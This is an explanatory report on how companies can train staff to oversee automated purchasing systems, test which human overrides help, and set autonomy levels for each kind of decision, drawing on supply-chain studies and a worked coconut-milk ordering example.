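# Retraining staff to oversee automated decisions and preparing for situations the system was not trained for

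## What people still do when decisions are automated

An automated decision system is software that makes or carries out a decision that staff used to make, such as how much stock to order. Some systems apply a fixed formula. Others use machine learning, in which software derives its rules from past data, or AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks and operate other software to do so. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) counts both rule-based software and AI as automated decision-making. Some of the people who used to decide usually stay on as overseers, a different job in which they monitor the system and intervene when it goes wrong.

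Supply chains offer many examples because replenishment (ordering goods to refill stock in shops or warehouses) consists of many small, similar decisions. A Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018), describes "hands off the wheel", an initiative that moved demand forecasting, ordering and price negotiation from well-paid managers to algorithms. In June 2022, two Amazon vice presidents presented the resulting system at a company conference. It decides what to buy, how much of it, and where to put it, according to Amazon Science. Other companies can now buy such software. DoorDash, a delivery company, uses a startup's software to automate 90% of purchasing for its DashMart stores, and employees handle the exceptions that the software flags, according to PYMNTS's *DoorDash Hands 90% of DashMart Purchasing to AI* (2026). GrubMarket's agent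 only drafts purchase orders, and staff can review each draft, according to EconoTimes' *GrubMarket Adds AI Agent to Draft Food Distributors' Purchase Orders*.

### One order line, decided twice

In this invented example, a wholesaler supplies small grocers from one warehouse. Its system places 10,000 order lines a day, each a single product and quantity on a purchase order, and five planners oversee the system. A planner is a supply-chain employee who decides, or oversees decisions on, what to order, make or ship, and when. The example follows the order line for tinned coconut milk, which arrives by ship 35 days after the wholesaler orders it.

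Before the system came, a planner ordered the coconut milk once a week, much as Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Flowr*, describe supermarket staff doing it. The planner pulled the sales figures into a spreadsheet, compared them with earlier years, looked at the calendar for holidays and promotions, and settled on a forecast of 20 cases a day. Stock had to last until the following week's order could arrive, which is 35 days plus 7. The planner added 160 cases as a safety margin, then subtracted the 300 cases in the warehouse and the 560 already at sea:

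order = 20 × (35 + 7) + 160 − 300 − 560 = 140 cases

A manager approved the order and the planner emailed it to the supplier.

The arithmetic is easy to automate, but the planner also knew things that were in no database. At Amazon, according to the Bloomberg report, a brand might tell a manager about a coming marketing campaign, and the manager would raise the order to meet demand that the algorithm had not forecast. Replacing the system's decision like this is called an override. Overrides were easy at first, but as the software proved accurate, Amazon increasingly discouraged them and required managers to justify each one.

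When the system decides, the same line goes through the same steps without anyone working in a spreadsheet. In Flowr, which Bandara and colleagues tried out with one supermarket chain, one AI agent forecasts sales of each product in each shop, a second compares stock with the forecast, and a third works out the quantity and drafts the purchase order. A person still approves every purchase order. Other agents contact suppliers, plan deliveries to shops and watch for problems such as late shipments.

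The invented wholesaler could not work that way. Each planner would have 2,000 of its 10,000 lines, which leaves about 14 seconds a line in an eight-hour day with no breaks. So the system sends most orders without anyone looking at them, including the one for 140 cases of coconut milk, and passes only the unusual ones to a planner, a step known as escalation.

### Bainbridge's argument

People in other industries have known about the weakness of this arrangement for decades. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about operators in the control rooms of process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She began with a designer who considers the operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer cannot work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection that includes the hardest ones, and automation has removed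 the easier work that used to give the operator practice.

People still have to monitor the automated system and take over from it when something goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that both duties are harder than they look. Handling a problem takes more skill than an ordinary shift does, yet operators' skills fade without use. People who ran a plant by hand would also arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time.

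Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Monitoring also poses a logical problem, because the company installed the system to decide better or faster than the operator, yet asks the operator to judge whether it is deciding well. Bainbridge thought a person could at most judge whether the decisions looked acceptable overall. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most spending on training people.

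Bainbridge's points about hand control and timing probably apply very little to ordering coconut milk, since a planner usually has hours or days where a plant operator may have seconds. Her point about knowledge applies better. She noted that the first people to watch an automated plant were former manual operators, who relied on skills their successors would never acquire. The wholesaler's five planners may be in the same position if all of them once placed orders by hand. Her paper supports its argument with scattered studies and doesn't measure the size of the effect. Still, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* used case studies from three fields that depend heavily on technology and found that the ironies remained even though machines had become faster and more reliable.

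### Trusting the system too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Psychologists call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. A planner makes an error of commission by approving the system's proposal to order 1,400 cases of coconut milk when that number came from a typing mistake in the sales records. It is an error of omission if the supplier has emailed about a strike but the planner never thinks to check the order because the system shows no warning.

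Experience does not seem to protect people from automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental work, found the bias in novices and experts, and in teams as well as individuals. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Wrong suggestions significantly reduced their accuracy, whatever their experience. The size of the effect is less settled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that it appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result.

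More accurate software may lead people to make more of these errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a comparison of the United States Military Academy with the general public, quotes a review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more of them with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. This fits Bainbridge's reasoning, since a planner who has seen only sensible orders for six months has little reason to look hard at the next one.

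Overseers can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice, which is called "algorithm aversion". People may overrate their own ability, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), or they may distrust a machine because it erred before or because they cannot see how it works. At the wholesaler, a planner might halve a good order because the system made a mistake in March. *What is Human in Judgment?* warns that aversion can do as much harm as automation bias, and in supply chains planners' overrides often lower profit. A course that taught overseers only to be suspicious could replace automation bias with aversion.

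### Situations unlike the training data

Overseers matter most when the system encounters a situation it has no basis for handling. A situation is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the data the makers used to train or tune the system. Distribution shift is a change in the world that makes new data differ from the training data.

Statisticians distinguish two main forms of shift. X stands for the inputs to a forecast (price, season, promotions) and Y for the outcome (cases sold). In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(X), changes but the relation between inputs and outcome, P(Y|X), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of an image model trained on daytime pictures and then used at night. In a concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same inputs lead to a different outcome. Usage varies, and *Handling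 Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) also uses "concept shift" for the arrival of categories absent from training. For an overseer, it is more useful to ask what has changed, and three supply-chain cases show how different the answers can be.

The first is an input the system has never seen, such as a new canned coffee that the wholesaler starts to stock with no sales history. Forecasters can use data from similar products. An NPR report on KQED's site describes Amazon looking at a shirt's colour, length and sleeves and at past purchases of similar clothes. How well this works depends on how similar the available products are. New inputs can also arrive all at once. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compared training data with supply-chain records from the COVID-19 pandemic, using a statistic that runs from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap).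 Six of the seven fields describing each item sold scored 1, because new products and trading partners had entered the data. Most of those fields are identity codes, which change whenever a firm takes on a customer, so the scores measure how much was new but don't show how much harm it did.

Panic buying is a different sort of problem because every input looks familiar. The product, price and week of the year are all in the records, but they no longer predict what people buy. *DriftGuard* (Alam, Rahman and Sadeqa, 2026) describes a large grocery chain in early 2020 whose toilet-paper forecasts missed demand by orders of magnitude, while supplies meant for restaurants piled up in warehouses. The software reported no errors and kept forecasting with unchanged confidence. The paper neither names the chain nor cites a source, so the story is best read as an illustration.

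In the third case, a rule or a route changes. Suppose a canal closes and the coconut milk takes a longer route that adds 12 days. Grocers still buy 20 cases a day, so the demand forecast is fine, but the lead time of 35 days is now too short. The safety margin of 160 cases covers eight of the 12 extra days, and the wholesaler then has none to sell for four. If a planner corrects the lead time, the system will order 240 more cases, but those will take the same slow route. Someone has to find a nearer supplier or ration the grocers. A tariff would similarly make the system's cost data wrong, since it would still select whichever supplier was cheapest on last year's invoices. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists outside interventions and changes of regime among the causes of concept shift, and both examples fit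 that description.

According to the EDPS, people often wrongly assume that a system will detect situations it was not trained for and hand the decision to a person. Many systems cannot reliably detect the limits of their competence, and even one that registers high uncertainty may continue if nobody has built in a way for it to stop and alert a person.

### Three aims of oversight

"Oversight" can mean several things, and an organisation needs to know which it wants before it trains anyone. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task, and they judge it by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe. They name three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this: handover, error detection and synergy.

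Handover means that a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of what it can do. If a canal closes, for example, a planner takes back control of every product line that came through it. The planner must be able to build an order without the system and know what is in the warehouse and at sea. Planners prepare for this mostly by practicing the old job, but they also need a way to keep track of current stock and shipments.

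Error detection is harder because nothing has visibly failed. The system is still running, but one of the day's 10,000 order lines is for 1,400 cases instead of 140. According to Gaube and colleagues, success depends on whether the error is detectable, whether the overseer can identify it, and whether any available intervention would work. A planner who is excellent at placing orders by hand could still be poor at detecting errors. Preparing for this task requires experience with wrong outputs and the traces they leave.

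Synergy means that people and the system together do better than either would alone, and it requires leaving good decisions untouched as well as correcting bad ones. In a made-up example, the system gets 100 of the 10,000 lines wrong, and the planners correct 60 of those but spoil 80 good ones. That leaves 120 wrong lines, 20 more than if the planners had not intervened, even though they caught most of the system's errors. The EDPS calls it misleading to assume that combining people and machines is inherently superior, and quotes a warning by Crootof and colleagues that a hybrid can "foster the worst of both worlds". To reach synergy, planners have to learn when their own information is better than the system's, and they can hardly learn that unless someone shows them how their past overrides turned out.

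## Finding where human judgment improves automated decisions

An organisation first has to learn which of its overseers' overrides improve on the system's decisions. It can then design jobs and training around those overrides. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled earlier studies and found that people working with AI often do no better than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. But an average over many tasks is weak evidence about one company's planners, and two retailers that tested their own staff found that some overrides helped and others did harm.

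A company can't tell from its ordinary records which overrides helped. Planners mostly override orders that look odd, and odd orders often turn out badly whoever decides them. If overridden orders earn less than the rest, the planners may have done harm, or they may just have picked the hard cases. To find out, the company can block some overrides at random and compare the results of those orders with the results where it let the override through.

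### Two retailers that tested their staff's overrides

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports a test of this kind at a retailer of replacement car parts. The company's software flagged products to remove from particular stores, and the merchants who manage its product range could override it by keeping them. For each of about 4,400 products, the company followed the software in a random 15% of the stores and the merchants in the other 85%. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

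That figure combines two opposite effects. Merchants raised profit on products in their growth stage, when sales are climbing, and lowered it on mature and declining ones. Per product and store, the gain on growing products was roughly three times the loss on the others. Growing products were presumably a small share of the total, since the overall effect was negative. Merchants may have done better on growing products because past sales understate demand for them, while a merchant may know why a product is catching on.

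*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two larger experiments run by Zalando, a European online fashion retailer. Each week, Zalando's software chooses a discount of 0 to 70% for each product in each country. Category managers, who each follow a narrow part of the range such as men's outdoor sportswear, can override the software with a deeper discount. Their overrides covered about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue. The managers often know about a fashion trend before it shows up in the data, but unlike the software, they always propose one discount for all countries.

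Before the first experiment, Zalando ranked the proposed overrides by predicted quality, using its own forecasts to compare the expected profit margin at the manager's price with the margin at the software's price. To limit the commercial risk, it tested only the worse half of the ranking, about 32,000 products in 12 countries. For 15 days it blocked every override in a randomly chosen part of this group without the category managers' knowledge. Blocking raised prices by 30% and cut sales by 65%, but increased profit by 237%. The percentage increase in profit was so large partly because profit without blocking was small. Huelden and colleagues split these products in two by predicted quality and found that, without blocking, one half would have made a loss and the other a profit.

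The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, and Zalando blocked overrides whatever their predicted quality. Across all those products, most of which had no override to block, neither revenue nor profit changed detectably. The effects are visible among the products that did have one:

| Overrides that Zalando blocked | Effect on revenue | Effect on profit |
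|---|---|---|
| First experiment: predicted worse half only | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: all | −38% | −13% (could be chance) |
| Second experiment: predicted worse half | −21% | +11% (could be chance) |
| Second experiment: predicted better half | −51% | −32% |

Blocking the better half of the overrides clearly cost Zalando money. The benefit of blocking the worse half is less certain. It was large in the first experiment but too small to distinguish from chance in the second, which Huelden and colleagues attribute to a smaller sample. Either way, a company that allowed or blocked every override would have missed the difference between the two halves.

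The software's own forecasts can identify good overrides of its prices. Huelden and colleagues attribute this to safety limits on the pricing software, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next. A category manager can go past those limits, and when the forecast also favours the manager's price, the override tends to be a good one. Ranking overrides by forecast needs no new tools, but if a planner overrides the system because its forecast is wrong, the ranking will give that override a low score. The ranking is therefore least reliable in out-of-distribution situations, when the planner's knowledge matters most.

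### Why people override good decisions

*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examines why managers at Zara, a Spanish fashion retailer, departed from the prices that software recommended for clearance sales. In a 2008 pilot, the software had raised revenue by almost 6%. After Zara introduced it more widely in 2010, managers often ignored it and kept using an older rule of thumb. That rule was based on how long the stock would last, although the managers' goal was revenue.

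In countries where Zara owned the shops, each extra week of remaining stock was associated with a 2.3% increase in the probability that a manager would depart from the recommendation, and each extra price the manager had to set was associated with a 6.8% increase. Franchise managers, however, showed a weak tendency to rely on the software more when they had more prices to set. Overrides caused by habit or a heavy workload are unlikely to help, because neither gives a manager information that the software lacks.

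Zara then showed managers the revenue measure that the software was designed to maximise, which made no significant difference. When it added a reference point for comparison, franchise managers followed the recommendations 9.5 percentage points more often, up from 46.4%. To learn from the results of their overrides, planners probably need to see what a good result would have been as well as the actual result.

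Planners can also count the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, models people who treat an AI's recommendation as independent of what they already know, even when both rest on the same facts. Suppose grocers bought 26 cases of coconut milk a day last week instead of the usual 20, and the system raised its forecast to 23 in response. A planner looks at the same sales figures, thinks 23 seems low, and adds another three. The planner feels better informed than the system but has just counted last week's sales again.

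The size of a change may help separate these overrides from better-informed ones. Fildes and colleagues (2009) analysed demand forecasts from four supply-chain companies. According to Baek and colleagues' summary, small adjustments by staff tended to make the forecasts less accurate and larger ones tended to improve them. A planner who changes an order from 140 cases to 400 has probably heard something relevant, whereas a change to 145 probably has no particular reason behind it. Size is only a rough guide, though, as Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite research by Tan and Staats (2016) in which departures from a prescribed process were good only if they were small.

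Sometimes the best response to frequent overrides is to change the software. According to Baek and colleagues, Sun and colleagues (2022) studied packing decisions at a warehouse and showed the value of an algorithm that anticipates and allows for workers' departures from its instructions. At the invented wholesaler, planners might keep rounding orders up to a full pallet. If the system had the pallet sizes, it could do the rounding itself, and planners could focus on overrides that need judgment.

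### An ordering game with three roles for people

The experiments at the two retailers tested overrides of removal decisions and prices. Baek and colleagues tested people on replenishment, together with a newer kind of adviser, a language model. This is software trained on large amounts of text, and it can read a product description and explain its reasoning.

They first compared automated methods on InventoryBench, a set of 1,320 simulated ordering problems that each follow one product for about 50 periods. Of these, 600 use real sales of H&M clothing and 720 use artificial demand patterns, such as a sudden rise. In some of them, orders arrive late or never. The score divides the profit by what a seller would earn by meeting all demand with no stock ever left over, and it counts a loss as zero:

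score = max(0, profit ÷ (profit margin per unit × total demand))

The basic formula follows the same reasoning as the coconut milk order but caps the size of any one order. It weights all past sales equally and assumes every order arrives. A language model could place orders alone, supply forecasts for the formula, or make the final decision using the formula's order as advice.

In the second part of the study, 69 people in a classroom played the game with three products: swimwear, a blazer and trousers. Each person had a different role for each product, assigned at random. In the first role, the person saw the formula's recommendation and placed the order. In the second, the person also saw the language model's recommendation and its reasons. In the third, the model placed the orders and the person could give it written guidance every four periods.

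| Who decides | InventoryBench | Classroom products |
|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.445 | 0.376 |
| Language model alone | 0.494 | – |
| Language model forecasts, formula orders | 0.501 | – |
| Formula advises, language model orders | 0.538 | 0.482 |
| Formula advises, person orders | – | 0.466 |
| Formula and language model advise, person orders | – | 0.534 |
| Language model orders, person gives occasional guidance | – | 0.464 |

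The InventoryBench column shows results for Gemini 3 Flash, which did best of the three models tested. The two columns use different problems, so scores can be compared only within a column. In the classroom, people with the final say did better than the formula and the combination of formula and language model. People who only gave guidance did not, and they averaged slightly below the model with no guidance.

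Having the final say helped so much more because a person who placed the orders could correct each one in the period when it went wrong, in exact units, and leave the others alone. A person who gave guidance might have to wait several periods, and then had to put the correction into general words such as "make more generous orders", which the model still had to turn into a quantity. Baek and colleagues accept that stronger models or a better way of passing on guidance could narrow the gap or reverse it.

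An average gain could also arise without anyone really gaining from the combination. Weak players might copy the model while strong ones ignored it. Baek and colleagues could not check this person by person, because nobody played the same product both with the model's advice and without it. They compared the whole spread of scores instead. Let F₀(t) be the share of people who would score t or less without the combination, where each person gets the better of their own score and the model's. Let F₁(t) be the share who score t or less with it. Then

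share who gain ≥ the largest value of F₀(t) − F₁(t)

As a hypothetical example, if 70% would score 0.5 or less without the combination and only 30% do with it, at least 40% must have gained. For the three classroom products, this minimum was between 30% and 60%. However, the average individual gain was clear only for the swimwear, and the estimate for the blazer was slightly negative.

The players mostly improved on the model in three ways. They reacted to sudden changes in demand that the model had not fully accounted for. They ordered fewer blazers for the summer and more before the autumn. A quarter of trouser orders were likely to disappear, and the players ordered more when they realised that some would never arrive.

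Missing orders matter because the basic formula goes on counting them. In the coconut milk example, the system subtracts 560 cases at sea. If a planner learns that those cases are lost, the correct order by the same arithmetic is 700 cases:

order = 20 × (35 + 7) + 160 − 300 − 0 = 700 cases

The system would order only 140. The language model sometimes caught this kind of error too. In one case, the formula recommended ordering nothing because it counted 936 units as on hand or on the way. The model determined that only 390 were real and ordered 210 more. In other cases, the model followed the formula's recommendation, and people intervened.

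The experiment gives limited guidance on professional planners. The players were volunteers in a class, with no money or jobs at stake. Each attended to one product at a time, whereas the wholesaler's planners could not give each line that much attention. The language models were small, fast models for their time, and the formula they advised alongside was simple.

### What newer software already corrects

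The advantage people added in these results could shrink as the software improves. People helped because they and the model made different mistakes, but language models can also notice most of what people noticed. In the benchmark, the models already detected shifts in demand that the formula missed. Baek and colleagues describe people and models as adding the same type of reasoning.

Some of it may already be gone, though larger language models are not the main cause. *SabreAgent* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Chinese online retailer JD.com, replaced the basic formula with better forecasting and ordering rules, which scored 0.618 on InventoryBench, against 0.538 for the best method in the original study. The software uses stock movements to work out whether past orders were lost and to estimate how many future ones will be lost. Having a language model prepare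 some parts in advance, including a seasonal sales curve for each product based on its description, raised the score to 0.631. The software doesn't use a language model once it is running.

Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Bellman Language Models*, reached a similar score of 0.625 by treating each order as an optimisation problem, again without a language model. They also tested Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model than those in the classroom study, on 60 problems. It scored 0.560 with the formula's advice and 0.559 without it, while their own method scored 0.598 on the same problems. In *AutoVend* (2026), a simulation of 20 vending sites over 180 days, four of five language-model agents also did worse than ordinary stock-control rules.

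These scores suggest that the students helped partly by making up for a weak formula. If a company finds that its planners often make a correction that improves results, it should ask whether better software could make it every time. Corrections for lost orders and seasonal demand are good candidates.

Language models may also take over adjustments for events that a company knows about in advance. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built at Trip.com, a travel company, that adjusts a statistical forecast for holidays, as planners often do, and records the reason for each change. In a test on ticket sales for one Chinese air route around the 2026 Spring Festival, the agent's forecasts for the holiday period were off by 33% on average, compared with 156% for one standard forecasting method and 263% for another.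 The test covered only one route and one festival, and it did not compare the agent with a human planner, who would also have known about the holiday.

These newer results don't rule out a human contribution, because none of the tests paired a person with the stronger software. InventoryBench also gives people and software much the same information. In a real company, planners hear news that is in no database, such as a grocer's remark that a rival shop is closing. Overrides based on such news are probably the most likely to stay worthwhile.

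### Running a blocking test

A company can find out which of its own overrides are worthwhile with a test like Zalando's. Suppose the wholesaler's five planners each propose 20 overrides a day, which makes 2,000 in 20 working days. The wholesaler blocks half of them at random, in these steps:

1. The planner enters the new quantity and a reason, such as a promotion, news from a supplier or a routine adjustment. The software stores this with the system's original quantity before anyone knows whether it will block the override.
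2. The wholesaler exempts overrides that it can't responsibly block. These include corrections of obvious errors, such as 1,400 cases instead of 140, and any line that a declared disruption affects.
3. The software decides at random which of the remaining overrides to block. For blocked ones, it sends the supplier the system's original order.
4. The wholesaler waits until the goods have arrived and had time to sell. For coconut milk, that means at least six weeks after the order.
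5. It calculates the profit on every line in both groups, including the cost of leftover stock and of sales lost to empty shelves.

Substitute products can distort the results of the third step. If the wholesaler allows a larger order for one brand of coconut milk and blocks a larger order for another, grocers may buy the first because the second has run out, which makes the first override look better than it was. To avoid this, Zalando grouped close substitutes into clusters and allowed or blocked overrides for a whole cluster at once. The wholesaler could do the same with all its tinned coconut products.

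It would probably be better to tell the planners about the test and its dates, explain that the results will be used to judge types of override rather than individuals, and keep the random choices hidden until the results are in. Zalando didn't tell its category managers about its own test, so the test could not change what they proposed. But five planners in one office would soon notice that their orders were not going out, and secrecy could damage their trust in the system. Planners who know about the test may propose fewer weak overrides while it runs, which would make overrides look somewhat better than they usually are.

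In these invented results, promotions account for 30% of the overrides and routine adjustments for 70%. The effect is the average profit on lines where the override went through minus the average on lines where the software blocked it.

| Reason for override | Let through | Blocked | Effect per override | Effect of allowing all 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 300 | 300 | +£12 | 600 × £12 = +£7,200 |
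| Routine adjustment | 700 | 700 | −£5 | 1,400 × −£5 = −£7,000 |
| All | 1,000 | 1,000 | +£0.10 | +£200 |

If the wholesaler keeps the promotion overrides and stops the routine ones, it gains £7,200 and avoids the £7,000 loss from routine adjustments. Removing the planners' power to override would avoid the same loss but also give up the gain. A manager who saw only the last row might do this, because they would conclude that overrides make no difference.

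Before it acts on the table, the wholesaler has to check that chance doesn't explain the differences. Profit varies from one line to the next for many reasons. Suppose its standard deviation, a measure of how far individual lines spread around the average, is £40. The uncertainty in the difference between two groups of n₁ and n₂ lines is then

standard error = £40 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The standard error is £3.27 for promotion overrides and £2.14 for routine ones. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, so a promotion override probably gains between £5.60 and £18.40, and a routine one probably loses between £0.80 and £9.20. Both ranges exclude zero, the second only narrowly. They would be wider if the wholesaler blocked overrides for whole groups of products at once, because sales of similar products rise and fall together.

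### Deciding which overrides to keep

The wholesaler can keep a type of override when the whole range lies above zero and stop it when the whole range lies below. If the range includes zero, it can continue the test or decide based on the cost of the planners' time. An override that takes four minutes costs £2 at £30 an hour, so one that gains £0.10 on average isn't worth making. Each planner can review a limited number of orders a day, so routine adjustments leave less time for promotions.

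The wholesaler should be able to recognise each type when a planner proposes an override. The reason for the override, the age of the product and the size of the change all qualify, and the studies above give grounds to try each. The wholesaler should choose these few types before it sees the results, because if it searches through 50 afterwards, two or three will probably look significant by chance. It should also check the rule on a fresh set of overrides, much as Zalando tried its ranking on a wider range of products in its second experiment.

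A ranking like Zalando's can further separate overrides of the same type. The system calculates the profit it expects from its own order and from the planner's, and accepts the override if the planner's figure is close or better. If it is much worse, the planner has to give a fact that the system doesn't have, such as "the supplier is closing for two weeks". "Sales look strong" wouldn't be enough, because the system already has the sales figures. This requirement lets planners use knowledge that a forecast-based ranking would otherwise reject.

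The rule applies to ordinary weeks. A test of a month or two may include no canal closure or panic buying, in which case it can't measure how much planners help when they have to take over from the system. The test also covers only the overrides that planners proposed, so it misses the wrong orders they approved without checking. Reducing that automation bias takes different training. The wholesaler may therefore still need all five planners, even if it finds that very few overrides are worthwhile.

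The test can direct the planners' daily work. They would spend less time on routine adjustments and more on talking to brands about promotions, following new products and checking news from suppliers. Training would use their own past overrides, showing the system's order, the planner's order and the eventual sales side by side, so that planners can see which of their reasons proved correct.

The answers will also change over time. If the wholesaler connects its promotion calendar to the system, the £12 gain may shrink, because the system will already have the promotions that planners used to add by hand. To detect this, the wholesaler can keep blocking a random tenth of promotion overrides and allowing a random tenth of routine ones. With the invented figures, that costs £720 in lost gains and £700 in avoidable losses for every 2,000 overrides proposed. A smaller share would cost less but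 take longer to reveal a change.

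## Setting what the system may do alone and who oversees it

Once a company knows which overrides help, it still has to decide which orders a person reviews before they go out. It does this by setting an autonomy level for each type of decision, which defines how much the system may do before a person must approve. The company also works out how many orders its overseers can review and assigns their jobs accordingly.

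### One purchase order at ten autonomy levels

Parasuraman and colleagues (2000) described a scale of ten autonomy levels. *Agentic AI for Supply Chain Resilience*, a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology (Pogna, 2026), applies the scale to supply chains. The table below shows how the order for 140 cases of coconut milk is handled at successive levels. It keeps levels 8 and 9 in their original sequence, which Pogna reverses.

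| Level | What the system does | The coconut milk order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The planner works out 140 cases in a spreadsheet |
| 2 | Offers every option | The planner sees all suppliers and permitted quantities |
| 3 | Narrows the options | The planner chooses between 100, 140 and 180 cases |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The system suggests 140 and the planner places the order |
| 5 | Acts if a person approves | The planner clicks "approve" and the system sends the order |
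| 6 | Acts unless a person vetoes in time | The order goes out at 4 p.m. unless a planner stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then reports | The order goes out and appears in that day's report |
| 8 | Acts, reports if asked | A planner who wants to know about the order has to look it up |
| 9 | Acts, reports if its own rules call for it | The planner hears about the order only if the system classes it as unusual |
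| 10 | Acts without reference to people | The order goes out with no report and no way to intervene |

Most practical choices lie between levels 4 and 7. At level 4, the system only gives advice. At level 5, it prepares the whole order and waits for approval, as Flowr did at the supermarket chain. At level 6, the order goes out even if nobody responds. At level 7, the planner learns of the order afterwards and can only cancel it or order less the following week.

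A company's official level can differ from its actual one. If the system proposes an order at 2 a.m. and sends it at 6 a.m., before any planner arrives, no one is there to veto it and the wholesaler is really at level 7. Requiring the five planners to approve all 10,000 lines would not provide real oversight either, because they would have 14 seconds for each line, which is enough time to click a button but rarely enough to check an order.

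### Five questions that set the level

The wholesaler can set a level of autonomy for each type of decision, because a single level would be too strict for some orders and too loose for others. To choose each level, it can ask how much an error would cost, how long the decision can wait, how good the data are, and whether it could stop the system and reverse the decision.

The cost of an error depends on the product as well as the quantity. If the system orders 1,400 cases of coconut milk instead of 140, the wholesaler has 1,260 cases too many, which grocers would take 63 days to buy. The extra tins tie up money and shelf space, but they won't spoil soon. If the system made the same mistake with fresh yoghurt, the wholesaler would have to throw most of it away.

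A decision can usually be reversed only before a deadline. Suppose the coconut milk supplier accepts cancellations until it loads the container, five days after the order. A planner who spots a mistaken order on day three can cancel it by email, but by day six the tins are on their way. Deleting the order from the wholesaler's own database doesn't cancel it with the supplier.

AI agents can create new errors while recovering from old ones. If an agent sends an order, receives no confirmation and sends it again, the supplier may ship the order twice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. In another benchmark it cites, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% when every action carried a unique key that let the receiving software recognise a repeat. An order number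 can serve as this key if the supplier's software checks it.

Waiting a day for approval does little harm with coconut milk, since it uses up only 20 of the 160 cases in the safety margin. Delay matters more when a lorry leaves in ten minutes and the system has to choose a substitute for a missing product. A company that wants a person to make such urgent decisions needs someone on duty who has the information ready.

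Poor data reduce how much the system can safely do alone, even for low-stakes decisions. The experts Pogna interviewed said that bad inputs lead to bad outputs however the system checks its own work. If warehouse staff record deliveries two days late, the system will reorder goods that are already on the shelf. New products are also a problem because their data, even if accurate, are scarce.

The last question is about the organisation more than the decision. Pogna's experts wanted a named person responsible for results, monitoring and logs, a separate environment for testing, and a way to roll changes back. They also advised starting with low-risk, well-defined tasks and giving the system more autonomy only as the safeguards are shown to work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists powers that include stopping an agent, pausing a process, withdrawing an agent's access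 to other software and cancelling actions it has prepared but not yet carried out. The wholesaler could hold finished orders for two hours before sending them, which would leave more time to cancel them.

The most restrictive answer should set the level. Good data don't make up for a decision that nobody can reverse. For the invented wholesaler, the results might look like this:

| Decision | Main consideration | Level |
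|---|---|---|
| Weekly reorder of tinned goods, up to twice the usual quantity | Cheap to correct for five days | 7 |
| The same reorder, more than twice the usual quantity | Costly if wrong, and can wait a day | 5 |
| Daily yoghurt order, due at 5 p.m. | Spoils quickly, little time | 6, with a planner on duty |
| First order of a new product | No sales history | 4 |
| New supplier on a one-year contract | Hard to cancel | 3 |

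The quantity limit in the first two rows sends the 1,400-case mistake to a planner. It would also send the planner a correct order for 700 cases to replace a lost shipment, and reviewing that order would take a few minutes.

### Six zones and a ceiling at level 7

Pogna developed a more formal way to set levels. In the first round of research, Pogna interviewed three AI experts and three experts on supply-chain resilience (the ability to keep operating through disruptions), held a focus group with practitioners, and did a case study of AI that handles claims. The second round added more interviews, a comparison with Airbus's automatic flight systems, and a focus group on testing AI with invented disruptions.

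The result is two sets of questions about each decision. Five ask whether the proposed system would make the supply chain more resilient. Four ask how much autonomy the organisation can govern, given how many steps and other systems the task involves, how much judgment it needs, the harm an error could do, and the organisation's data and safeguards. The answers place a proposal in one of six zones:

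| Zone | Value for resilience | Ability to govern it | Permitted levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reject | Low | Low | None |
| 2. Feasible but not valuable | Low | High | None, unless it raises productivity |
| 3. Valuable but not governable | High | Low | 1–4 |
| 4. Governed autonomy | High | Moderate | 5–6 |
| 5. Bounded autonomy | High | High | 7 |
| 6. High autonomy | Any | Any | 8–10, discouraged |

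Routine coconut milk orders would probably fall in zone 2, because automating them saves labour but does little to protect the wholesaler from disruption. Companies that automate mainly to save labour will therefore get more from the four questions on governing autonomy than from the zones.

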